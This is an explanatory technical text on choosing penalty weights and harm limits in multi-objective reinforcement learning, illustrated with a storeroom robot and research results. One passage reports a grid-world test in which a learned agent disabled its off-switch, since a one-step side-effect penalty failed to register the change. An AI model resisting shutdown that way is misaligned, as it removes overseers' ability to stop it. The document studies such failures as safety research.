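Because of these ties, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend replacing the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarization. This rule takes a policy's shortfall from the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimizes the largest product. In the storeroom the best possible values are a reward of 10 and a harm of 0, so the mixture has shortfalls of 2.4 and 4. With a weight of 5 on reward and 3 on harm, both products are 12. Every other achievable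 point makes at least one of them larger, so these weights select only the mixture. The rule also works for a robot that must settle on one plan. With equal weights it selects Brisk, whose larger shortfall is 4, against 5 for Clumsy and 6 for both Careful and Hasty. However, as with other non-linear rules, its objective is no longer a step-by-step sum. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms handle only stochastic policies.

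### When the gap remains

Before relying on the convexity theorem, a designer should check for four conditions. Any one of them can bring the gap back:

- The deployed policy has to be deterministic.
- Reward and harm come from different models of the environment, and the policy has no memory.
- Somebody cares about what happens in single runs, and not only about averages.
- The class of policies in training leaves out some of the randomized ones.

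It is often reasonable to require that a deployed policy be deterministic. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a randomized policy lets a random number generator make part of the decision, which is hard to justify to the people who have to carry it out. Randomness can also be lost by accident. If engineers train the 60/40 mixture but deploy the robot so that it always takes its most probable choice, it runs Hasty every time and breaks six items. A fixed schedule of three Hasty runs and two Careful ones would give the same averages as the mixture without randomness, if the robot can keep count from one run to the next.

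The condition about models matters, for example, when a team measures reward in an ordinary simulator and harm in a stress test with slippery floors. The two tests have different transition probabilities, so no single occupancy measure describes both. Grand-Clément shows that the set of scores achievable by stationary policies may then not be convex, although the set achievable by policies with memory still is. In his example, an agent that takes its two actions equally often scores about 0.67 in one model and 2.67 in the other, while a policy that remembers its first move can score 0.67 and 3.33. The example has no point like Brisk, because its curve of stationary policies bends in the favourable direction, but the guarantee no longer holds in general. Maximizing even an equally weighted sum also becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving every case.

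### Single runs and averages

The mixture has an expected harm of 4, but no run breaks exactly four items. It breaks six items in 60% of runs and one item in the other 40%. Brisk breaks four in every run. Whether the mixture is better depends on whether the owner judges the average over many runs or each run separately.

Let u be a utility function, which gives the value of any combination of reward and harm. Researchers distinguish two ways to apply it:

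- The scalarized expected return (SER) is u(E[R], E[H]). It averages first and then applies the utility function to the averages.
- The expected scalarized return (ESR) is E[u(R, H)]. It applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results.

Hayes and colleagues note that the two are equal if u is a weighted sum. They differ when u is non-linear. Take the cubic penalty that favoured Brisk earlier, with utility R − 0.03H³, and suppose that each plan does the same harm in every run.

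| Policy | Harm in a run | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Brisk | 4 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Hasty | 6 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| 60% Hasty, 40% Careful | 6 or 1 | 5.68 | 3.70 |

An owner who judges averages prefers the mixture by a wide margin and would do slightly better with 53% Hasty, which scores 5.72. This fits Luo and Pappas's result that a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies is best for any strictly increasing utility of the expected totals.

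An owner who judges single runs prefers Brisk. To this owner, a coin toss between plans is worth the average of their values, so randomizing can never beat the better plan. No weight on the raw harm selects Brisk either. Felten and colleagues say that the parts of the frontier a weighted sum misses are valuable to users who have a non-linear utility, want a deterministic policy and judge by ESR.

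*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites the rule that SER suits a policy that will run many times with results that accumulate, while ESR suits one that will run only a few times or whose results do not accumulate. Deliveries accumulate over a year, and so do breakages of cheap stock. But if a single bad run could injure someone or close the storeroom, good runs on other days do not make up for it. Many safety penalties are meant for harms of that kind, so averages may not be enough. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that ESR takes risk into account automatically.

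Designers have fewer tools for ESR. According to Felten and colleagues, most published algorithms optimize SER or a weighted sum. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define Pareto optimality over whole distributions of returns. They give autonomous driving as an example of a task where averages leave out too much.

### Whether neural networks are rich enough

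The convexity proofs above assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can set its action probabilities independently in each state. A neural network computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so training that changes its behaviour in one state usually changes it in others. The proofs do not establish how large a network must be for its achievable set to be convex or nearly convex.

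Some policy classes cannot represent the best randomized policy. In robot control, for example, a network commonly outputs the centre and spread of a normal distribution, and the robot's movement is drawn from that distribution. Suppose the best policy passes an obstacle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot favour both sides and avoid the middle. A spread wide enough to include both sides would often steer the robot into the obstacle.

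Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence with policies of this type in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*. They chose a weighted sum because of Lu and colleagues' theorem, then trained a single network that takes the weights as input and outputs the parameters of a policy. On six of the seven simulated robot tasks they tested, the network produced a continuous range of trade-offs. On the seventh, in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, many different weights led to the same corner of the frontier, and two similar weights gave clearly different policies. Two rival methods covered more of the frontier on that task, with hypervolumes about 4% and 7% larger.

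Shu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weighted sum's inability to find the flat and concave regions of the frontier. The theorem predicts flat regions, where ties occur, but concave regions should not exist if the policy class is rich enough. Either the networks could not represent the missing policies or training failed to find them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the true frontier of this task. Six successes in seven suggest that the gap is often small for such networks, but these tasks trade off quantities such as speed and energy use, where intermediate behaviour is easy to produce. Choosing between two very different plans would be a harder test.

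Training is a separate obstacle because the training problem can be nonconvex even when the achievable set is convex. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore proves only that its algorithm approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. Such a point may be far from the frontier.

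A designer can train one network to be careful and another to be hasty, then pick one at random before each run. The expected total reward and penalty then lie on the line segment between those of the two networks, even if neither network could represent a mixture of the two behaviours. The compromise holds only on average, because each run is still entirely careful or entirely hasty.

### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

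So far the case for a weighted sum has been that it can reach the frontier. The economist John Harsanyi gave a more ambitious argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which implies that a rational compromise between several parties has to be a weighted sum. He wrote about people in a society, but the mathematics applies equally to objectives. The theorem has three premises:

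1. Each person ranks lotteries (gambles over outcomes) by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. This is a Pareto condition.

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

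The proof resembles the one for occupancy measures. By the third premise, society's score for a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two, and by the second premise society's score is the average of its two scores. Society's score is therefore a function of the individual expected utilities that preserves averages, so it is linear apart from a constant.

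Suppose one party in the storeroom wants as many deliveries as possible, another wants as few breakages as possible, and both judge lotteries by expected numbers. Harsanyi's theorem implies that an owner who ranks lotteries by expected utility, and goes along with the parties whenever they agree, must maximize R − λH for some λ. The theorem doesn't specify λ, and it requires the right measure of harm. If the second party regards six breakages as more than six times as bad as one, its utility might be −H³, and the theorem then supports a sum such as R − 0.03H³ instead of one that uses the raw count. Preferring Brisk to the mixture is consistent with the theorem once the harm measure reflects how bad a single run can be.

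Critics reject different premises. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak rejects the requirement that every rational person maximize expected utility. She argues that a person may reasonably give extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes, beyond what their utilities express.

Peter Diamond, replying to Harsanyi in 1967, accepted expected utility for individuals but not for society. Suppose only one of two people can receive a benefit, and society is indifferent about which one does. Under expected utility, society must also be indifferent between giving it to the first person outright and tossing a fair coin. Diamond thought the coin better because it gives both people a chance. If he is right, randomizing can have a value that no weighted sum of the individual utilities can represent.

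In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), Marc Fleurbaey rejects the Pareto condition when outcomes are risky. Two people might each prefer a gamble to a safe option, although everyone knows in advance that the gamble will leave one of them very badly off. He argues that an observer who can foresee that result need not defer to their agreement. He still uses expected utility to evaluate outcomes for society, but applies the Pareto condition only where there is no risk or where everyone ends up equally well off.

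Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark accepted the theorem but disputed the conclusion Harsanyi drew from it. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, but Harsanyi treated them as amounts of well-being. Without that assumption, the theorem does not show that society should maximize total well-being. The same objection applies to a designer's penalty, because a utility function can correctly predict which gambles the owner will accept without measuring how much damage the robot does.

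## Choosing the penalty weight and testing how sensitive the result is

Harsanyi's theorem requires a weight but does not determine its value, so a designer who maximizes R − λH still has to choose λ. Its meaning is easy to interpret, since λ = 2 means that one broken item cancels two delivered boxes. Its effect on the robot's behavior is harder to predict, since λ = 1.19 selects Hasty and λ = 1.21 selects Careful. Few owners could say which of these two weights matches their own preferences.

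### Jumps and steep slopes

When the robot chooses among separate plans, a small change in λ can make its behaviour jump. At λ = 1.19, Hasty scores 2.86 and Careful 2.81, so the robot picks Hasty. At λ = 1.21, Hasty scores 2.74 and Careful 2.79, and it switches to Careful. Harm falls from 6 to 1 and reward from 10 to 4, but the best score falls only from 2.86 to 2.79, so a designer who watches only the combined score would notice nothing unusual.

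A weight close to a jump also leaves little room for measurement error. At λ = 1.21, Hasty overtakes Careful if Hasty's true reward is more than 10.05 instead of 10. At λ = 2, Hasty's reward would have to exceed 14. Careful is the best plan for any weight between 1.2 and 4, so a designer who wants Careful should choose a weight well inside that range.

Along a smooth frontier the behaviour changes continuously, but it may change fast. Let f(H) be the highest reward available at each level of harm, and suppose that returns diminish, so that the curve bends downwards. Maximizing f(H) − λH gives

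f′(H) = λ,

which means that the robot accepts more harm until one further unit adds exactly λ to the reward. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ gives f″(H) × dH/dλ = 1, so

dH/dλ = 1/f″(H).

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the frontier bends. Raising λ by one unit cuts harm by 0.5 if f″ = −2 and by 10 if f″ = −0.1. To keep harm within 0.5 of a target, the designer must therefore set λ to within 1 in the first case and to within 0.05 in the second. On a straight stretch, f″ is zero and all the points have the same weighted score at a single value of λ, as the mixtures of Hasty and Careful do at λ = 1.2.

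Whether this sensitivity matters depends on how the designer chose λ. Suppose the owner regards one breakage as equal to 1.21 boxes. Running Hasty by mistake then lowers the owner's score by only 0.05 of a box, from 2.79 to 2.74. On a smooth frontier, a weight that is wrong by Δλ lowers the intended score by about (Δλ)²/(2|f″|). With f″ = −0.1, a weight that is 0.2 too low raises harm by 2 but lowers the score by only 0.2. The behaviour is most sensitive to λ where someone with that exchange rate would be almost indifferent between the options. But designers rarely start from a considered exchange rate. They usually adjust λ until the harm looks tolerable, and because they care about the level of harm, a sensitive weight is a real problem for them.

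### Units and the spacing of weights

The weight λ is measured in reward per unit of harm. If the owner scores each delivery as 100 points instead of 1, λ must be 100 times as large to leave the robot's choices unchanged. If the owner counts broken items by the dozen instead of individually, λ must be 12 times as large.

Some changes of unit are easy to overlook. Suppose a penalty applies to every time step the robot spends within a metre of a person, and engineers halve the length of a step so that the robot can react faster. The same behaviour now receives twice the total penalty, while the reward for a delivered box stays the same, so leaving λ unchanged doubles the penalty's effective weight.

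Ramirez and colleagues give units as one reason why a weight that works for one task or network often fails on another. They add that using several penalties makes the search harder because the designer has to choose all the weights together. Trying every combination of seven possible weights for each of three kinds of harm would take 343 training runs.

Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced results either. For example, if the highest reward on the frontier at harm H is f(H) = 4√H, the condition f′(H) = λ gives H = 4/λ².

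| Weight (λ) | Harm (H) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 |

Three of the four weights give a harm of 1 or less, and none gives a harm between 1 and 4. To get harms of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a designer would need weights of 2, 1.41, 1.15 and 1. As Das and Dennis explained in their 1997 article, each weight gives the point where the frontier has a certain slope, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced slopes, but the points themselves may bunch together.

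Designers who don't know the right order of magnitude often space their weights by a constant ratio instead. This covers a wider range, but the results can still cluster. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 data points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, with any shortfall standing in for harm. They tried a weight of zero and 19 others, spaced by a constant ratio from 0.0001 to 100. The fourteen smallest weights left the average between 50% and 54%. The next weight, 2.15, raised it to 75%, and the remaining five gave averages between 89% and 99.5%.

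None of the twenty weights came close to the 70% target. A method that adjusts the weight during training settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15. With a weight of 2.15, the classifier was only 74% accurate, compared with 84% at the 70% target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well have included a suitable weight.

### How normalization during training changes the weight

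Even with fixed units, the penalty weight a designer chooses may differ from the one that takes effect in training, because many training algorithms rescale the score before using it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models, runs the model several times on the same prompt and scores each run. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each run.

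Suppose four runs all fail the task and two of them also incur a penalty of 0.01. The scores are 0, 0, −0.01 and −0.01, with an average of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The normalized signals are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 0.001 or 10 would give the same four signals.

In another group, two of the four runs succeed and earn 1 each, and one success and one failure incur the 0.01 penalty. The signals are 1.01 for the clean success, 0.99 for the penalized success, −0.99 for the clean failure and −1.01 for the penalized failure. With the same λ, the penalty makes a difference of 0.02 here and 2 in the group where every run failed, which is a hundred times as much.

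Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a general formula for this effect. Let σ_H be the standard deviation of the harm within a group and σ_S that of the combined score. If harm is measured in its own standard deviations, its effective weight is

λσ_H/σ_S.

When every run fails, only the penalty varies, so σ_S equals λσ_H and the effective weight is 1 whatever λ is. The formula is exact for the signals computed from any one group of runs, but it doesn't determine which policy the agent has after thousands of groups.

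Girgis and colleagues' preferred remedy is to normalize reward and harm separately, then apply the weights. In the group of four failures, the reward signals are then all zero and the harm signals are +1 or −1. A weight of 0.01 scales the harm signals to +0.01 or −0.01, so a small weight now has a small effect.

They compared the two methods on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each step onto lava, which covers 20% of the tiles. They trained agents with nine fixed lava weights from 0 to 1. When they normalized the combined score, even the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. Judging by the four failed runs, this is probably because an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal, so in many groups only the lava penalty varies. When they normalized the two signals separately, lava visits fell gradually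 as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often. The weights also interacted more sensibly. Adding a penalty for a low battery made these agents step on lava more often at lava weights up to 0.5, but did not change the lava visits of agents trained on the normalized sum.

It isn't obvious that the gradual response better reflects the intended meaning of the weights, though Girgis and colleagues argue that it does. The agent loses little reward by detouring around lava as long as it arrives within the 80 steps allowed, so an exact optimizer of the weighted sum would avoid most lava at any positive weight, including 0.01. The difference in success is better evidence, because an agent that maximizes R − 0.01H should hardly ever give up a goal worth 1 to avoid a penalty of 0.01.

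A driving experiment in the same paper shows the effect on a harder task. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, using a weighted sum of four scores. They first weighted the scores equally at 0.25, then raised the weight on staying within the drivable area to 0.8 and lowered the others. When they normalized the sum, the share of real scenes in which the car stayed within the area barely changed, from 62.5% to 64.3%. When they normalized each score separately, it rose from 66.1% to 76.5%. However, the share was 78.9% before fine-tuning, so all four fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model on this measure.

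A drawback of separate normalization is that λ no longer fixes an exchange rate between reward and harm. With a reward weight of 1, one unit of harm cancels λσ_R/σ_H units of reward, where σ_R and σ_H are the within-group standard deviations of reward and harm. In a group of eight runs where half succeed, each lava touch cancels λ units of reward if half the runs touch lava once, but about 1.5λ if only one run does, because σ_H is smaller. The penalty for each unit of harm therefore grows as harm becomes rarer. That may be welcome, but the designer didn't choose it, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

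GDPO, which another group published in 2026, also normalizes each signal separately. According to Girgis and colleagues, it addresses the difficulty of expressing priorities through weights by counting some terms only after a more basic score passes a minimum. It was tested on school mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers, proper format, whole-number answers and brevity.

| Model and method | Average length in tokens | Correct answers |
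|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 330 | 77.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO | 350 | 80.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, GDPO | 127 | 76.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO | 257 | 88.7% |

Under GDPO, the larger model wrote much shorter answers than the smaller one and was no more accurate. Under Constrained GRPO, which learns its weights from stated limits, the larger model kept its advantage. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Constrained GRPO, so it may favor that method. Still, it suggests that separate normalization makes the effect of the weights more consistent, though it does not show how to choose them.

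### A procedure for tuning the weight

A designer who decides to use a fixed weight can search for it in six steps:

1. Fix the units. Write down what one unit of reward and one unit of harm mean, how long a run lasts, and whether the training algorithm normalizes the score. Any later change to these reopens the search.
2. Start with a weight so high that the agent does almost nothing. If it still does harm, the penalty is not measuring that harm, or the agent cannot avoid it, and a lower weight will not help.
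3. Lower the weight by a constant factor, such as 3, until the harm exceeds what the owner will accept. Train every agent from the same starting point.
4. Bisect. Try the geometric mean of the lowest acceptable weight and the highest unacceptable one, keep the half of the interval that still contains the target, and repeat.
5. Repeat the promising weights with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run. Then test the chosen weight with new seeds, because a weight that was picked for its good results has probably also been lucky.
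6. Report the reward and harm for every weight tried, with the spread between seeds, and not only for the winner.

Starting with a high weight makes the early agents too cautious rather than too harmful, which matters most when the tests take place in the physical world. It also makes it important to train each agent from the same starting point. In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, the penalized sum is cos x + λ sin x. Its slope at x = 0 is λ, so gradient descent that starts there stays there for every positive weight. A designer who began with a high weight and kept training the same agent as the weight fell would find no harm at any weight and wrongly conclude that even a tiny penalty is enough. If the search began at x = π/2 with a low weight, the agent would stay at the maximum harm however high the weight rose.

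Bisection works because a higher weight never increases the harm of the best option. Suppose option A is best at λ₁ and option B is best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

R_A − λ₁H_A ≥ R_B − λ₁H_B and R_B − λ₂H_B ≥ R_A − λ₂H_A.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(H_A − H_B) ≥ 0, so B does no more harm than A. This holds for any shape of frontier, provided that training finds the best option for each weight. Real training may not, and one run that misses the best option can send the search into the wrong half of the interval.

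Bisection also reveals jumps in harm. Suppose the storeroom's owner wants a harm of about 4 and searches between weights of 1 and 2. The search tries weights of 1.41, 1.19, 1.30, 1.24 and 1.22, which give harms of 1, 6, 1, 1 and 1. The interval keeps shrinking, but the harms at its two ends stay at 6 and 1, so more runs would only locate the jump more precisely. The owner should settle for Careful or switch to a method that can reach the options in between, such as a harm limit.

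Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Reporting the full sweep of weights guards against this, because readers who see only the final weight cannot tell whether a slightly higher one would have removed most of the harm with little loss of reward.

### How many runs a target takes

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much training such a search takes on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They penalized the share of the network's connections that were active, aiming for at most 50%. They bracketed the target with weights of 0.001 and 1, then bisected on a logarithmic scale until the active share was within one percentage point of 50%, training one network for each weight.

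| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven complete training runs. This was a favourable case, since the active share fell steadily as the weight rose and the experiment had only one penalty. Repeating each weight with five seeds would have taken 35 runs. That takes little time for a network that trains in minutes, but it could make the procedure impractical for a large language model.

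The final network, with 50.5% of its connections active, satisfied the stopping rule but was slightly over the stated limit. If the limit is strict, the best of the seven networks is the one with 46.9% active. Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the target hurts performance. The classifier with the 70% target supports that claim, but this experiment doesn't, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that left only a quarter of the connections active.

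### Weights on side-effect penalties

Early work on side effects shows what happens when the penalty weight λ is at either end of its range. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation and tested it in small grid worlds. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The penalty adds up how much each action, compared with doing nothing for one step, changes the agent's ability to pursue 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. To make λ comparable between situations, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue those goals if it did nothing.

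This normalization limits how large a useful weight can be. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The change in its ability to pursue those goals therefore equals its entire ability, and after the division the penalty is exactly λ. The agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, so when λ is above 1 it never finishes. At λ = 0.9, finishing is worth only 0.1 even if the agent has damaged nothing. The limit also depends on the units of reward, so for a goal worth 10 it would be 10.

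A small λ, by contrast, lets side effects return. In a grid world where a crate blocks the way, agents with small weights began to push it into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Turner and colleagues used a default of 0.67, and they suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

The comparison runs with relative reachability used a weight of 0.2 to match earlier results. Relative reachability counts only losses and compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains and makes a new comparison at each step. Because the measures differ, their weights don't show which method is more cautious, and a designer who replaces one measure with the other has to tune the weight again from scratch.

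Turner and colleagues proved that their learning algorithm's value estimates converge for any λ, but the proof doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is safe. In one test, the agent was supposed to leave an off-switch alone, and the version that learned without a model of its world failed. They explain the failure with an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch keeps the agent running indefinitely, which is worth 250 at their default discount factor. But the one-step comparison shows a change of only 1, because the shutdown was still a step away. Tuning λ is a poor remedy, because multiplying it by 250 would also multiply the penalty on every harmless action.

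### One weight for several tasks

A penalty weight can also work on one task and fail on a similar one. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their penalty applies when the estimated value of a situation is lower than implied by the rewards recorded over the next several steps plus the estimated value of where they lead. This penalty is unrelated to safety, but choosing its weight poses the same difficulty. The table shows the average success rate over eight seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

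| Weight | Maze | Scene | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 2.5 | 79.5% | 93.8% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 90.0% | 35.0% |

Only a weight of 1 achieved a success rate above 90% on all three tasks. A team that tuned the weight on the scene task alone might have chosen 2.5, which did slightly better there but had about a third fewer successes on the puzzle. The weight also affected how much results varied between seeds. In the maze, the standard deviation was 3.1 percentage points at a weight of 1 and 26.2 at 2.5, so a single run at 2.5 could have looked excellent or poor.

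Yang and colleagues' theory does not predict this sensitivity. They proved that, for a small problem with a separate value for each situation, setting this weight to any non-negative number leads to the same solution if two other penalties are high enough. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where the weight clearly made a difference. They also derived a condition that the weights must meet to keep the estimated values from falling without limit during training. When they set this weight to zero and met the condition by raising the other two penalties, the values stayed bounded, but the success rate on these tasks never exceeded 4.2%.

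Yang and colleagues chose their weights on the tasks they used for such comparisons, so the table is better evidence that performance varies with the weight than that 1 would be the best choice on a new task. However, they then kept the same weight across all ten groups of tasks in their main experiment, where average success rates ranged from 1.6% to 89.8%.

### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

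All these searches end with a fixed weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, instead adjusts λ while the agent is in use. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times a penalty, where the penalty measures how differently a group of overseers scores the action and a safe default. The system then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which records how bad the outcome was, and updates the weight:

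λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05, one full loss raises the weight by 0.95η and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 safe steps to reverse that increase.

The paper proves a bound on the average loss. Let λ₀ be the initial weight and Λ a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the safe default. After n steps, the average loss is at most

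α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

When the weight is above Λ, the agent takes only the default action, which causes no loss, so the weight falls. If the weight starts at or below Λ + η, it therefore never exceeds Λ + η. The updates sum to the final weight minus the initial one, so η times the sum of all the terms ℓ − α is at most Λ + η − λ₀. Dividing by ηn gives the bound.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It needs no assumption that the future resembles the past, which is a strong property for a system in use. Its assumptions concern the setup instead:

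- The default action never causes a loss.
- The overseers score every other action differently from the default, so that its penalty is positive.
- The sets of possible situations and actions are finite.
- The system observes each loss exactly and at once.

Relaxing the last assumption weakens the bound only slightly. If loss reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n. Random errors that average out to zero add a term proportional to 1/√n, and the bound then holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

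The bound can take a long time to become useful. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, Λ = 2 and λ₀ = 0, the average loss could still be as high as 0.26 after 100 steps. The bound falls to 0.071 after 1,000 steps and 0.052 after 10,000. A higher initial weight shortens this period. A larger η does too, but it makes the weight swing more. Better overseers also tighten the bound. When overseers give a harmful action nearly the same scores as the default, only a very large λ will stop the agent from choosing it, so Λ is large and the bound is loose. In the paper's code-editing experiment, the measured rate of harm stayed within four percentage points of every target.

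The bound applies to an average, so it allows bursts of harm. With the same numbers, if the weight λ has fallen to zero, the agent could cause a full loss 22 times in a row before λ rose above 2. A long safe period can push λ below zero, and the agent would then gain by departing from the default. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, as the paper's code-editing experiment does. The bound still holds because this change can only raise λ.

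The bound also doesn't guarantee any reward, since an agent that always takes the default action satisfies it. It covers only the losses the designer chose to measure. According to the paper, the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after a loss has occurred. If the storeroom robot could start a fire, the controller would make it more cautious only after the first fire.

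## Setting a limit on harm instead of a weight

A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can state that amount directly instead of searching for a weight that produces it. The storeroom's owner might tolerate four breakages per run and want as many deliveries as possible within that limit. The problem is then to

maximize R subject to H ≤ ε.

Optimization researchers call this the ε-constraint method. It can reach every Pareto-optimal option. Ramirez and colleagues note that these include options that a weighted sum misses.

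To prove this, take any Pareto-optimal option P and set ε equal to P's harm. Any other option within the limit has no more harm than P, so if it had more reward, it would dominate P. That is impossible because P is Pareto-optimal, so P solves the problem. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the achievable set, so it also covers options inside the convex hull.

| Harm limit (ε) | Best plan | Reward |
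|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | Idle | 0 |
| 1 to just under 4 | Careful | 4 |
| 4 to just under 6 | Brisk | 6 |
| 6 or more | Hasty | 10 |

No weight selects Brisk, but any limit from 4 to just under 6 does. On the original Deep Sea Treasure map, where almost every weight leads to the nearest or the furthest treasure, ten different step limits lead to all ten treasures.

An optimizer can still return a dominated option when several options tie for the highest reward within the limit. Hasty and Reckless both deliver ten boxes, but Hasty breaks six items and Reckless breaks eight. With a limit of 8, the optimizer may return either. The designer can avoid returning Reckless by adding a second step that picks the least harmful of the tied options. If only one option has the highest reward within the limit, it is Pareto-optimal.

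The owner also has to say what the limit applies to. If it applies to expected harm and the robot may choose its plan at random, the best choice at ε = 4 is to use Hasty with 60% probability and Careful with 40%, which delivers 7.6 boxes on average. If it applies to every run, Hasty is ruled out because it breaks six items, and Brisk is best. Most research on constrained reinforcement learning limits expected harm. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also covers limits on tail risk, such as a cap on the probability that a run exceeds the allowed harm. Its method penalizes only the runs that exceed the allowance, so the agent must keep track of the harm it has done so far.

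### Adjusting the weight until the limit is met

With five plans, a designer can find the best permitted one by reading down a list. A neural network has far too many possible policies for that, so designers usually turn the limit into a weight that changes during training. They write the score as

R − λ(H − ε),

where λ is now a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on this score with λ held fixed, then measures the harm and updates the multiplier:

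λ_new = max(0, λ + η(H − ε)).

λ rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, and the step size η determines how quickly λ changes. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

Suppose the storeroom's limit is 4, η is 0.25, λ starts at zero, and the policy step always finds the best single plan for the current λ.

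| Round | λ | Plan | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Hasty | 6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Hasty | 6 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Hasty | 6 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Careful | 1 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Hasty | 6 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 1.25 | Careful | 1 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 0.5 | Hasty | 6 | +0.5 |

Round 7 starts with the same λ as round 2, so rounds 2 to 6 repeat forever. Each cycle contains three rounds of Hasty and two of Careful, so its average harm is 4 and its average reward is 7.6, the same as for the 60/40 mixture. But Brisk never appears, and a designer who stops training after any round is left with either Hasty or Careful.

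The ε-constraint problem can reach every Pareto-optimal option, but the most common method of solving it misses the same options as a weighted sum, because every policy step maximizes a weighted sum.

The multiplier is still useful because it measures how much the best expected reward rises as the limit is loosened. With randomized plans, raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 adds 0.12 boxes to the best expected reward, or 1.2 boxes for each extra breakage. That rate is the weight at which Hasty and Careful tie, and λ keeps moving around it.

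If no plan can meet the limit, the multiplier λ keeps growing. Suppose the owner removes Idle from the list and still demands zero breakages. Every remaining plan breaks at least one item, so λ rises by at least 0.25 in every round. Ramirez and colleagues treat this growth as a useful diagnostic, since it often means the limit is impossible to meet.

Some algorithms cap the multiplier, which can hide this signal. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, keep theirs between zero and a maximum. They report that their results depend little on the maximum and that removing it does little damage. But in the storeroom, if λ could not exceed 1, the robot would run Hasty in every round and break six items when the limit is four. A designer who caps the multiplier should check whether it is stuck at the maximum.

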